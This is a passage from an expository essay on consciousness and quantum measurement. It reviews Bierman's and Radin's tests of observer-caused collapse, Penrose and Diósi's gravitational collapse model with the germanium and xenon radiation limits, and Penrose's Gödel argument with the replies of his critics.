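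The result counts only against a version of the thesis that also assumes people can sense the difference between a collapsed state and an uncollapsed one. Suppose the source has a 36 per cent chance of decaying in a given interval. If the first observer looks, his awareness collapses the state, and both observers see a count in 36 per cent of intervals. If he doesn't look, the second observer's awareness collapses it, again with a count in 36 per cent of intervals. The second observer sees definite results in the same proportions either way, so he can't tell whether the first observer looked. A version of the thesis that respects the Born rule, as Wigner's did, therefore predicts a hit rate of 50 per cent.

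The experiment also had a practical flaw, because the delay was only a few microseconds and conscious perception takes a few tenths of a second. The second display therefore responded long before the first observer could have been aware of anything. Shimony and his colleagues acknowledged in a later comment that the delay should have been long enough for a person to notice.

Bierman repeated the test with a delay of one second. When a Geiger counter detected a decay, a computer randomly determined whether the first observer was flashed a signal. The second observer always heard a beep a second later. Bierman recorded her brain's electrical activity rather than asking her to guess, because by the time she guessed, her own awareness would have collapsed the state. He hoped to find a difference in the first 300 milliseconds, before she became conscious of the beep.

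Thirty people provided usable data, in runs of 120 decays. Bierman compared ten peaks in the average brain response and found that three differed significantly depending on whether the first observer had seen the flash. If the ten comparisons are independent, three or more would reach significance by chance about 1 per cent of the time.

The three peaks are probably not independent. Two of them are only 24 milliseconds apart, come from the same electrodes and show almost the same difference, about one microvolt. If we count them as one, there are two significant differences in nine comparisons, which would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Bierman wrote that strong claims need strong evidence, and planned a control with a non-quantum source.

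There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Because quantum evolution is linear, the part of the state in which the brain hears a beep evolves as if it were the only part. The early response should therefore be the same whether or not someone has already collapsed the state. A real difference would be evidence against ordinary quantum mechanics, not just for one interpretation of it.

The physicist Paul Kwiat has planned a related test that uses the human eye to detect single photons. It would compare what people see when the photons are in a superposition with what they see when the photons are in classical states. Wigner would have expected no difference, and Kwiat told Scientific American, in *The Human Eye Could Help Test Quantum Mechanics*, that anyone who trusts quantum mechanics should expect none.

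### Attention and the double slit

The best-known positive claims come from Dean Radin and his colleagues at the Institute of Noetic Sciences in California. *Consciousness and the double-slit interference pattern* (Radin, Michel and colleagues, 2012) reports six experiments with 137 people. A laser shone through two slits, each a hundredth of a millimetre wide, onto a camera with a single line of 3,000 pixels. The laser, slits and camera were in a sealed black box inside a shielded steel room.

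Each participant sat about two metres from the box. In the first experiment, a session had 40 periods of 15 seconds, and at the start of each period a computer voice said "Please influence the beam now" or "You may now relax". Participants were supposed to imagine directing their attention to the slits. If this seemed too abstract, the experimenters suggested mentally blocking one slit, pushing the beam through one of them, or becoming "one with" the apparatus. A graph showed participants how they were doing.

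To measure the interference, the computer separated the camera's image into its closely spaced double-slit bands and the much broader pattern that each slit produces alone. The main measure, R, was the strength of the bands divided by the strength of the broader pattern. Radin and colleagues predicted that R would fall when people focused their attention.

Over 250 sessions it did fall, by 4.36 standard errors, which would happen by chance about six times in a million. Another 250 sessions with nobody present showed no effect. Radin and colleagues define effect size as the number of standard errors divided by the square root of the number of sessions, which gives −0.26 for the first experiment and about −0.28 for all six together. They would call this small by the standards of psychology. Effect size here measures how consistent the effect was, not how much the light changed. Radin's group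 later put the physical change at about 0.001 per cent.

Earlier results were mixed. A team at York University found a non-significant change in the wrong direction, and a follow-up at Princeton found a barely significant change in the predicted direction. A third experiment, with a different kind of interferometer, found a significant reduction, mostly in nine sessions with experienced meditators.

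Even a reliable effect would not be good evidence for Wigner's thesis. For Wigner, a mind collapses a state when it becomes aware of a result, and these participants never learned which slit any photon went through. Radin and colleagues add the assumption that attention can act on a distant system as if it were gaining information. Wigner could be right even if this assumption is false. And if attention did reduce the interference, it might do so by affecting the laser or the camera rather than by causing collapse.

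Critics have offered several explanations for the 2012 result. Pallikari, in *Did Attention Really Collapse the Photon Wavefunction?*, attributes it to a shift in the data processing that would lower R from about 0.36 to 0.03 when participants paid attention. That drop seems far too large, since Radin and colleagues report that R varied by an average of only 0.5 per cent within a session in their first experiment.

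### A commissioned replication

One of the original study's funders commissioned a stricter test, which Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019) describe in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*. Radin chose the participants and ran the experiment himself, but he had to fix the analysis in advance and carry it out without knowing which condition the data came from. Twenty-five people each completed ten sessions, and each session was matched by a sham session with nobody in the room, for a total of 10,000 trials.

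Each trial consisted of two 30-second periods. Some participants concentrated and then relaxed, others did the reverse, and the rest followed the same instruction in both periods as a check. Radin's hypothesis predicted a significant difference for each change of instruction, in opposite directions, but neither difference appeared.

In the sham sessions, which had no observer, the light in trials labelled "concentrate, then relax" still differed in the predicted direction by about 0.016 per cent (p = 0.021). This is more than ten times the effect Radin's group had claimed. Walleczek and von Stillfried conclude that the method has a hidden bias that could be mistaken for an effect of consciousness.

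They describe this as a false-positive rate of 50 per cent, but that means only one test out of two. If there were no bias, at least one of the two tests would give a result this extreme about 4 per cent of the time, and Radin's 250 earlier control sessions had shown no effect. The sham result therefore suggests a bias but does not prove one. The failure of the planned test with people weakens Radin's claim more than the sham result does.

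In a commentary on the article, Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020) pointed out that Walleczek had funded the study as director of a private foundation, and that they had left it unpublished at his request. Radin's group accepts that the planned analysis found no effect, but says that the experiment differed in two essential ways from the group's earlier ones. It has also tried two other analyses of the data. These can suggest what to test next, but they don't change the result of the planned analysis.

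### Two years of online data

Radin's group also ran the experiment over the internet in 2013 and 2014, with a computer imitating a participant at regular intervals as a control, and reported a significant effect. Tremblay (2019), in *Independent re-analysis of alleged mind-matter interaction in double-slit experimental data*, describes a mistake in their statistics that Walleczek and von Stillfried had pointed out to him. Radin's group had discarded the highest and lowest values before drawing random samples from the data to see how much the average varies by chance. The sample averages then vary too little, so chance results look significant. The extreme values have to be removed from each sample separately. Tremblay's original article contained the same mistake, and the journal published a *Correction* (2021) with a revised version.

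After the correction, the results of the 2013 sessions with people shifted in the predicted direction, but not significantly (p = 0.07). They also depended on which of the 19 central bands he examined. For one band, the 2013 control sessions, with no person involved, showed a significant shift in the opposite direction (p = 0.007).

A programming error had reversed the feedback in the 2014 sessions, so the display encouraged participants to strengthen the interference. Radin's group changed the sign of that year's results and combined them with those from 2013. Tremblay objected that this could turn a random fluctuation into support for the hypothesis. The 2014 sessions showed no significant effect when analysed separately.

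Radin's group then changed the hypothesis. *Psychophysical Effects on an Interference Pattern in a Double-Slit Optical System* explores whether attention affects how much the interference varies, rather than consistently weakening it. The group developed the new analysis on the 2013 data, applied it to the 2014 data, and found significant differences between people and the computer in both years. Using separate data for the second step was sensible, but the 2014 data did not really provide a fresh test, because Tremblay's analysis of both years had helped prompt the new hypothesis.

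### The 2025 study

For his next experiment, described in *Observer Influence on Quantum Interference*, Radin (2025) searched worldwide for people experienced in focusing their attention. Forty-seven participants each received a specially built optical device. In some periods they watched a signal based on the brightness of one part of an interference pattern, and in others they didn't. The device also recorded another part at the same time as a control, which nobody watched.

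The combined results did not support any of Radin's three preregistered hypotheses. For one of them, people who practised focusing their attention outward did significantly better than those who focused inward (p = 0.008). *Psychophysical interactions in an optical diffraction system*, Radin's summary of the project, identifies the first group as magicians and the second as meditators. It also describes the results as partial support for the idea that consciousness causes collapse, which is generous given that the main predictions failed.

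Radin also reports an exploratory finding with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Interference declined steadily in the watched part of the pattern compared with the unwatched part, but only while people were watching. Sessions with nobody present showed no such trend. If the statistical model is right, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the p-value doesn't rule out a fault in the apparatus or an influence from its surroundings. To confirm the finding, researchers would have to predict the decline before running a new experiment.

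In September 2026 the institute described a newer experiment to find out whether sensor recordings of two spots of laser light stay undecided until someone observes them. Aroa (2026), in *Does the Mind Shape Reality?*, presents this as a test of von Neumann's and Wigner's ideas. If consciousness causes collapse, the stored data might be in a superposition until someone looks. But by the Born rule, the proportions of results would be the same whether someone looked immediately or later, so the thesis alone gives no reason to expect a difference.

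## Penrose's theory of collapse by gravity and its laboratory tests

Penrose objects that, under Wigner's theory, a planet without conscious life would have no definite weather until someone observed it. Weather magnifies tiny disturbances, so quantum events among the air molecules would eventually affect where a storm forms. If only a conscious being can collapse a quantum state, nothing on the planet would select one of the possible outcomes. If a space probe photographed the planet, the clouds in the picture would become definite when somebody on Earth opened the file.

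This doesn't refute Wigner's theory, any more than the radioactive rocks did, but it makes the theory hard to believe. For much the same reason, Wigner had rejected the idea that his friend was in "suspended animation".

Penrose agrees with Wigner that linear evolution really fails, but he thinks gravity is the cause. He calls this kind of collapse objective reduction, or OR. On the lifeless planet, two different weather patterns put so much air in different places that a superposition of them would end almost immediately. In a 2019 interview, *Roger Penrose on Spacetime, Consciousness, and the Universe*, Penrose told the physicist Sean Carroll that collapse has "nothing to do with observers" and that "it's the collapse that creates our consciousness".

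### Why a superposition should have a limited life

The argument starts from a conflict between superposition and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In this theory, mass curves space and time, so clocks run slightly slow near a heavy object. Suppose a small ball is in a superposition of two places. Each part of the superposition then has its own space-time, and a clock near one of the places runs at different rates in the two space-times.

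To describe how a quantum state changes, we need a single time that applies to the whole state. But general relativity gives no exact way to match moments in different space-times, and the coordinates we put on them are only labels. *Gravitational effects in macroscopic quantum systems*, a 2021 analysis of the proposal, explains that Penrose expects this ambiguity to matter even where gravity is weak enough for Newton's theory to describe it.

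In quantum mechanics, a state's energy determines how fast it oscillates in time. If the rate of time is ambiguous, so is the energy. Physicists already know of systems with an uncertain energy, such as unstable atomic nuclei, and the larger the uncertainty, the sooner the nucleus decays. They usually measure the lifetime and infer the uncertainty. Penrose does the reverse. He estimates the uncertainty in energy, E_G, and infers that the superposition lasts for a time of about

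τ ≈ ħ/E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. After that, the ball is in one place or the other. Hameroff and Penrose compare τ to the half-life of a radioactive atom, because it is only an average and the moment of any particular collapse is random.

Penrose gave Carroll a second version of the argument, based on the principle of equivalence, under which a gravitational field is locally the same as an acceleration. Someone who falls freely near the ball feels no gravity, and in Einstein's theory free fall is the natural point of view for doing physics. A ball in two places has two gravitational fields, and so two standards of free fall. Each standard has its own vacuum, the state that quantum theory describes as empty space, and the usual rules don't allow superpositions of states with different vacuums.

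*On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality* (Penrose, 2026) cites a recent experiment that confirmed an effect of free fall on quantum states. This version of the argument uses that effect, but its key step concerns a gravitational field in superposition. The experiment didn't test that step, because the field was the Earth's, which was not in a superposition.

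### How long different objects would last

E_G measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ, in gravitational terms. At each point, subtract one mass density from the other to get δρ. Then

E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Penrose gives a more intuitive description for an object that has simply moved. Imagine two copies of it in exactly the same place, and pull one away to the other location. E_G is the energy this takes if the only force is the gravity between the two copies. For a uniform ball of mass *m* and radius *R*, displaced by a distance *d* of at least 2*R*, it works out as

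E_G = Gm²(6/(5*R*) − 1/*d*)

A ball with a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre has a radius of 0.49 micrometres, about the size of a bacterium. If the two places are many radii apart, we can ignore the 1/*d* term, and E_G is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joules. Dividing ħ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) by this energy gives a life of 0.65 seconds. If the places are only one diameter apart, the life is 1.1 seconds.

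Calculating E_G from clock rates gives the same value. *Towards a theory of wavefunction collapse Part 1* (2017) derives E_G by multiplying the difference in clock rates between the two space-times by the energy contained in the object's mass. Our ball's own gravity slows clocks inside it by an average of 1.8 parts in 10³⁶. By E = mc², the ball's mass is equivalent to 90 joules. Multiplying 90 joules by 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ again gives 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joules.

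For balls of the same density, the lifetime of the superposition is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the radius. The table gives lifetimes calculated from the formula for objects displaced by many times their own radius.

| Object | Mass (kg) | Life of the superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Single nucleon (a proton or neutron) | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 15 million years |
| Sodium nanoparticle of 170,000 dalton | 2.8 × 10⁻²² | 2,000 years |
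| Sodium nanoparticle 100 times heavier | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 year |
| Ball with a radius of 0.49 micrometres | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.65 seconds |
| Pointer of one gram | 10⁻³ | less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds |

The theory looks attractive because, by these numbers, atoms and molecules stay in superposition long enough for any experiment, while a pointer settles on a reading too quickly for anyone to notice. If the counter in the locked room registers the ammonia molecule at noon, the theory has the state collapse then.

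The figure for the nucleon is based on a ball with a radius of 10⁻¹⁵ metres, and we shouldn't take it too literally. *Gravitational Effects in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) notes that, by Penrose's account, the argument doesn't establish how to treat a single isolated particle as its state spreads through space. The formula doesn't support Hameroff and Penrose's claim that a 10-kilogram cat in superposition would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. For a ball of water with the cat's mass, it gives about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, which is still far too short to observe.

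Papers also differ in how they define E_G. Penrose's original derivation gives a value twice that of the formula above, and some experimenters use one 8π (about 25) times as large, which would cut the lifetime of the ball's superposition to 0.026 seconds. The argument only estimates τ, so a factor of two hardly matters, but a factor of 25 matters considerably in designing an experiment.

### Does the argument work?

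Penrose admits that his proposal is incomplete, and he has no equation for how a collapse unfolds. He told Carroll, "I don't have a theory", and he expects the real one to differ from quantum mechanics as radically as Einstein's theory of gravity differs from Newton's.

*On Penrose's theory of objective gravitationally induced wave function reduction* (2021) finds a problem in how Penrose estimates E_G. He subtracts the gravitational acceleration at a point in one space from the acceleration at the same point in the other. But if the two spaces cannot be matched exactly, "the same point" has no exact meaning, and neither does the difference. Penrose can reply that he is estimating the size of an error, and that a rough match is good enough for that when gravity is weak.

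*Gravitational effects in macroscopic quantum systems* raises a more serious objection. It finds that when gravity is weak, the gravitational self-energy is the same however one slices space-time into successive moments. If the energy doesn't depend on the choice of time, it is hard to see why it should measure an ambiguity in time. The paper concludes that there is no physical justification for connecting the lifetime to this energy. Gravity could still collapse superpositions at some other rate, but the objection removes the reason for believing the numbers in the table.

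Carroll, who favours many-worlds, suggested to Penrose that gravity might separate the two parts of a superposition without any collapse. The two parts would have slightly different gravitational fields, which would affect the surroundings differently and so cause ordinary decoherence. Carroll said he had not worked through the equations. Penrose answered that Everett's followers also need something to define a "world", and that a definite space-time would be a good candidate.

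These objections show that the formula is a conjecture that does not follow from general relativity and quantum mechanics. It may still be right, and experimenters can check the number it gives.

### Diósi's version

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi had already proposed the same lifetime in the 1980s, and Penrose credits him. Diósi derived it differently, arguing that nobody can measure a Newtonian gravitational field with unlimited precision, and that this uncertainty in the field makes superpositions of heavy objects collapse.

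Unlike Penrose, Diósi also wrote an equation for the collapse. It has the same general form as the one Wigner proposed in 1982, but mass density replaces the quantities connected with rotation. The collapse behaves like random noise that acts on all matter all the time. For a ball in two places, the noise removes the interference in a time ħ/E_G.

In both versions, if the mass of a particle sits at a single point, E_G is infinite and every superposition collapses instantly. The mass therefore has to be spread over some width, R₀. The smaller R₀ is, the larger E_G becomes and the faster the collapse. Diósi came to treat R₀ as a new constant of nature, to be measured by experiment. Penrose instead uses the actual quantum spread of the particles, so he has no number to adjust. In a solid, this spread is roughly the distance over which each atomic nucleus jiggles, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres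 in a germanium crystal at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

For the ball in the table, R₀ hardly matters. Almost all the energy comes from separating the ball's total mass, and the concentration of that mass in nuclei adds only about a millionth. R₀ matters a great deal when the displacement is tiny. Hameroff and Penrose discuss a cube of crystal ten micrometres across, displaced by about the diameter of a nucleus. If the cube's mass were spread evenly, it would hardly differ from its displaced copy. Because the mass is concentrated in small, dense nuclei, the difference is much larger, and the superposition should end much sooner.

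### A search for radiation under a mountain

Experimenters can look for Diósi's noise without putting anything into a superposition, because it gives every particle small random kicks, even in an object already in one place. The kicks heat matter slightly. If R₀ were 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a nucleus, a thin gas would warm by roughly 9 degrees a day, which clearly doesn't happen. The kicks also make charged particles emit radiation, because any accelerated charge does.

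*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for this radiation. The team calculated that the protons in a nucleus emit together, so a germanium nucleus, with 32 protons, emits 32², or about a thousand, times as much as a single proton. The total also increases as R₀ shrinks, in proportion to 1/R₀³.

They used a germanium detector eight centimetres across, surrounded by copper and lead, in the Gran Sasso laboratory under a mountain in Italy. The rock reduces cosmic rays by a factor of almost a million. Over about 62 days the detector recorded 576 events in the energy range they had chosen. A simulation of the known radioactivity in the equipment accounted for 506 of them.

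With Penrose's value for R₀, Donadi and colleagues' formula predicts about 144,000 events from collapse. They detected 576 events, 70 more than the 506 in their simulation of the background. Chance alone would not usually produce so large a gap, though the simulation may have missed some of the background. Even if collapse caused all 70 extra events, the prediction would be about two thousand times too high. They concluded, with 95 per cent probability, that R₀ is greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

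Larger detectors have since raised this limit. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, pushed it to about 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres after a correction and a conversion to Diósi's convention. The best limit comes from XENONnT, a detector built to look for dark matter using liquid xenon. At the low energies it measures, the radiation from electrons and nuclei partly cancels, and the analysis had to allow for that. It found no sign of collapse and put R₀ above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, according to Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*

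### Which versions are excluded

The 2021 paper concluded that Penrose's proposal, "in the present formulation, is ruled out". Three of its authors, including Diósi, also wrote the 2026 paper, in which Curceanu and colleagues make the narrower claim that the experiment excluded a combination of Diósi's equation and Penrose's value for R₀. It did not test the lifetime ħ/E_G, because that formula alone doesn't predict any radiation.

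Diósi's equation remains viable if R₀ is above the XENONnT limit. Such a length would be strange, because it is larger than the distance between neighbouring atoms in most solids and nothing else in physics gives a reason to choose it. Donadi and colleagues had already objected that a free R₀ has no justification. But the ball in the table would still collapse in 0.65 seconds, because its radius is a thousand times the limit.

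Another possibility is to change the noise. Diósi's noise is equally strong at all frequencies, and the detectors look for energetic photons, which come from the high frequencies. A noise that fades at high frequencies could collapse heavy objects without producing many of these photons. Curceanu and colleagues accept this but insist that anyone proposing such a noise must specify exactly how it fades, so that other experiments can test it at lower frequencies.

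Penrose replied in 2026 that his own version involves no heating. He thinks Diósi's does because each collapse makes matter jump. Suppose a ball goes into a superposition of left and right, and later collapses to the left. Penrose says that in "classical reality" the ball was on the left from the moment the superposition began. Its path is smooth, so it gets no kick and emits no radiation. Both possibilities existed until the collapse, but only in what he calls "quantum reality".

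His reason is that, in relativity, the order of distant events can depend on the observer. For some observers, the right-hand possibility could disappear while the left-hand one still had some chance of disappearing too, so the ball might vanish altogether. Dating the outcome back to the start of the superposition avoids this absurdity, but Penrose acknowledges that a collapse then seems to affect the past.

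The reply is consistent with the data, but it has no equation, so nobody can calculate what else it implies. If an experimenter brings the two possibilities back together before any collapse, they interfere, and Penrose doesn't say where the ball was in classical reality while they were apart.

Donadi and colleagues also had a reasonable basis for their stronger conclusion. They assumed that collapses happen at random, like radioactive decays, and derived the radiation from this assumption and the formula for the lifetime. Hameroff and Penrose had made the same comparison in 2014. The experiment was therefore a fair test of a natural way to complete the theory. It ruled out that version, and Penrose now has to specify a replacement.

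### How close experiments are to testing the lifetime

A direct test needs a heavy object in two well-separated places for long enough, and no experiment has yet met all these conditions at once. Donadi and colleagues list some that came close. In one, physicists put rubidium atoms in a superposition of places half a metre apart, but an atom is far too light. In another, some 10¹⁶ carbon atoms in diamond shared a superposition, but only for about a trillionth of a second and over a distance smaller than an atom.

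In Penrose's theory, a large mass alone does not make a superposition collapse quickly. A vibrating crystal described in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* had an effective mass of 16 micrograms, more than ten million times that of the ball in the table. But its two states were only 10⁻¹⁸ metres apart, about a thousandth of the width of a proton, so the two arrangements of mass were almost identical. If the crystal's nuclei are spread out about as much as those in germanium, the formula gives the superposition a lifetime of more than 100,000 years.

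The same paper reports the record for interference between well-separated places, set with sodium nanoparticles at the University of Vienna. The team announced the result in 2025 and published it in 2026. The particles were about 8 nanometres wide, and their superpositions were more than ten times as wide. They flew at 160 metres per second through three gratings made of laser light, spaced 0.98 metres apart.

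Particles on ordinary paths can also form bands behind the gratings, so the team tested for interference by varying the power of the middle laser. The contrast of the bands changed as quantum mechanics predicts, and not as it would for ordinary paths. Heavier particles, of up to a million dalton, produced clearer bands, but at that mass and speed quantum mechanics and ordinary paths predict the same bands, so these aren't evidence of superposition.

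This record doesn't count against Penrose, because his formula gives the superposition a life of 2,000 years and the flight took about 0.012 seconds, which is too short by a factor of about five trillion. The Vienna team thinks that a vertical version of the apparatus could increase both the mass and the time by a factor of 100. The predicted life would then be about a year and the flight would last 1.2 seconds, which is still 25 million times too short. To match the ball in the table, experimenters need an object 3.5 million times heavier than the nanoparticles and have to keep it in superposition about fifty times as long.

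Penrose and three colleagues proposed a different approach in 2003, using a tiny mirror of about 10⁻¹² kilograms. A single photon would push the mirror if it took one path but not if it took the other. Donadi and colleagues calculate that the mirror's superposition would last 0.002 to 0.013 seconds, or 0.05 to 0.33 seconds in the convention used here. Nobody has isolated such a mirror well enough from heat and vibration. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose thought tests of this kind were close to the limit of existing technology, but in October 2026 Curceanu and colleagues wrote that a direct test still requires better techniques.

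Penrose told Carroll that he also has hopes for Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of atoms so cold that they share a single quantum state. Christian had argued earlier, in *Why the Quantum Must Yield to Gravity*, that a condensate or a superconducting circuit would be the right system, but for another reason. Christian accepts Penrose's reasoning for a full quantum theory of gravity, but thinks that a suitable test must superpose masses that rotate relative to each other, not just masses in different places, which would make the ball and mirror experiments unsuitable.

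If Penrose's formula does apply to the ball, a superposition would last 0.65 seconds on average and have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving for five seconds. Reliable interference after five seconds would therefore refute the formula, along with Diósi's equation for any R₀ much smaller than the ball. Other conventions for E_G would only increase the disagreement with the result.

A loss of interference would be harder to interpret, because stray gas and heat radiation also destroy it. The experimenters could vary the pressure and temperature, which change ordinary decoherence but not E_G. They could also try a smaller ball. Gas molecules would hit a ball of half the radius a quarter as often, but by Penrose's formula its superposition should last 32 times as long.

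## Penrose on conscious selection and the self

Penrose's formula estimates how long a superposition lasts but doesn't predict which of its parts survives. In ordinary quantum mechanics the outcome is random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Penrose suspects that the selection instead follows a law that no computer could simulate, and that human understanding and choice depend on it. He has no equation for this law, and his reasons for believing in it come mostly from mathematical logic.

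### What Penrose has claimed

In the last chapter of *The Emperor's New Mind*, excerpted on Rabinowitz's web page *Penrose*, Penrose divided the mind-body problem into a passive question, how a brain gives rise to consciousness, and an active one, how a conscious will can move a body whose motion physics seems to determine already. He then asked what advantage consciousness gives the creatures that have it, which assumes that it does something. His answer was judgement, and he considered the ability to tell truth from falsehood by intuition the hallmark of consciousness.

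In a passage from *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that Loewer quotes, Penrose was "tentatively putting forward" the idea that consciousness is a manifestation of an entangled state inside brain cells, and of that state's part in the interplay between quantum and classical activity. By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose held more firmly that suitably organised collapses result in moments of "conscious awareness and/or choice", so a collapse can produce an experience without a decision, as when someone notices a noise. They also argued that if an algorithm fixed all our thoughts, there would seem to be no room for free will.

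Some readers credit Penrose with more than this. In *Active Agents, Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, Kak (2000) describes the self as the result of neural hardware "tapping the ground consciousness", and cites Penrose among others. This reading has some basis, since Hameroff and Penrose hold that simple collapses everywhere are "proto-conscious" events, which brains have evolved to organise. But they list the idea of consciousness as a "ground of being" among views outside science, and contrast it with their own. A separate consciousness that the hardware taps is closer to the position Kak defends, partly from Indian philosophy, in *The Limits to Machine Consciousness* (Kak, 2017). That paper also reports that Penrose thought consciousness non-algorithmic because it is a global phenomenon. Penrose has written about the wholeness of conscious thought, but his main argument that it is not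 an algorithm comes from Gödel's theorem.

Penrose is partly responsible for the confusion between his view and Wigner's. On the last page of *The Emperor's New Mind* he wrote that only consciousness can conjure a "theoretical" universe into actual existence. That sounds like Wigner, but in Penrose's physics the universe does not depend on observers.

### The Gödel argument

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a computer to apply. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove some true statement about whole numbers. The philosopher John Lucas argued from this in 1961 that minds are not machines, and Penrose took up the idea in both books.

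*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) summarises the simplest version of Penrose's argument, which concerns computations that never stop. For example, a computer searching for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, and we can see this without running it. Now let A be an algorithm that contains every method mathematicians have for telling that a computation never stops.

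1. Number all the computations that act on a single whole number *n*, and call them C₀(*n*), C₁(*n*), C₂(*n*) and so on.
2. Give A two numbers, *q* and *n*. If A(*q*, *n*) stops, that is its verdict that the computation C_q(*n*) never stops. Assume that A is sound, which means that its verdicts are always true. It may also run for ever without reaching one.
3. Consider only the cases where *q* and *n* are equal. A(*n*, *n*) acts on a single number, so it is somewhere on the list. Suppose it is number *k*, so that A(*n*, *n*) is the same computation as C_k(*n*).
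4. Let *n* equal *k*. Then A(*k*, *k*) is the same computation as C_k(*k*). If it stopped, that would be a verdict that it never stops, and the verdict would be false. Since A is sound, this can't happen, so the computation never stops.

We have just worked out that C_k(*k*) never stops, but A can't establish this. Anyone who knows what A is, and knows that it is sound, therefore knows something that A can't establish. We could add this fact to A, but there would then be another fact of the same kind that the improved algorithm couldn't establish. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

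As *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains, Gödel thought that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some truths of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas and Penrose went further by ruling out the second possibility.

### Do we know that our methods are sound?

Critics accept the four steps but object to the claim that we know A is sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the basic objection to an earlier version of the argument, by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, which *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) places at the start of a very large literature. We have proved only that *if* A is sound, C_k(*k*) never stops, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that C_k(*k*) never stops, we have to assume that A is sound, and a computer allowed the same assumption reaches the same conclusion.

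The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* how humans are supposed to see that a system is consistent, and whether everyone can do it or only mathematicians of Penrose's calibre. In *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply he gave at a 2016 meeting with Penrose, he tried the test on himself. He would bet his left leg that the usual axioms for whole numbers are consistent. The standard axioms of set theory also seemed consistent to him, but he had no idea whether a stronger system, with an added axiom about enormous infinities, was consistent. He was guessing from experience, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a computer from doing the same.

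In a 1989 review of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Daniel Dennett compared Penrose's argument with one about chess. No practical algorithm guarantees checkmate, but computers still win by running algorithms that usually work. Mathematicians could likewise succeed by running an algorithm that doesn't guarantee truth.

Penrose (1996) answered nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind* in the journal *Psyche*. He accepted that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but said that these are correctable and that his concern was what people could perceive in principle. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding" would collapse. That exaggerates the danger, because science relies on arithmetic and calculus, which hardly anyone doubts, and not on every method of proof that humans might ever accept. The Gödel argument requires that all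 of those methods be sound and that we know they are.

Solomon Feferman, a leading logician, was one of the nine. He found several technical errors in the book, including a confusion between two kinds of consistency, and thought that Penrose's efforts might be "largely wasted". Penrose corrected the errors and pointed out, fairly, that they didn't affect the argument. Like Penrose, Feferman didn't believe that the mind is a computer, so loyalty to that view can't explain his criticism, though Penrose uses it to explain some of the other critics' objections.

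### Unknown algorithms

Mathematicians may use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Gödel couldn't rule this out. Penrose admits that it is logically possible but finds it far-fetched. An algorithm that captured all human mathematics would have to deal with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory. Answering such questions never helped our ancestors to survive, so natural selection could hardly have produced such an algorithm. Penrose thinks evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which we later applied to mathematics.

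According to Aaronson, Penrose was suggesting by 2016 that this argument could replace the one from Gödel. Aaronson replied that claims that something couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology. He added that if the ability to prove theorems had to compete with more useful abilities under natural selection, we would expect only "a tiny subset of the population" to be obsessed with mathematical truth, which is what we find. A more basic problem is that a general ability to understand could be computational and could have been useful enough to evolve. To exclude this, Penrose has to rely on the argument from Gödel again.

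*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which most reviewers missed. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought it much more interesting than the first. Suppose that F is a formal system and that someone shows it to a mathematician. She doesn't know whether F captures all the methods of proof open to her, but she can reason as follows:

- If I am F, then F is sound. So is a larger system, F′, which consists of F and the statement "I am F".
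- F′ has a true Gödel sentence, which it can't prove. (This sentence corresponds to the statement that C_k(*k*) never stops.)
- But I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F, and that is the kind of thing F′ ought to be able to prove. So I am not F.

Chalmers objected that the problem is her confidence that her own methods are sound, since nobody can know this about themselves without contradiction. Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only for someone who judges every kind of statement. He imagined an oracle that judges only whether given computations never stop, and is always right. It can believe in its own reliability without contradiction.

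The example works only because the oracle isn't a computer. By another of Gödel's theorems, a consistent program that can do arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The second argument therefore also depends on whether mathematicians *know* that all their own methods are sound. A defender of the computer model can reply that mathematicians merely have good reason to be confident of it. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) attempts to repair Penrose's argument. It still assumes soundness, but only for a much smaller part of what a person asserts, which is easier to accept.

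The philosopher John Burgess remarked in 2000 that logicians don't all agree on exactly where the fallacy in Penrose's argument is. This helps Penrose's case a little, but logicians can still agree that the argument is fallacious.

### What a computer should be unable to do

Maudlin, another of the nine critics, objected that everything a person ever says and does is finite, so some program could reproduce it from a list of stored responses. Penrose answered that the list would have to cover every possible question and follow-up, which would make it exponentially larger than the person's memory. He added that whoever compiled it would need to understand mathematics to get the answers right.

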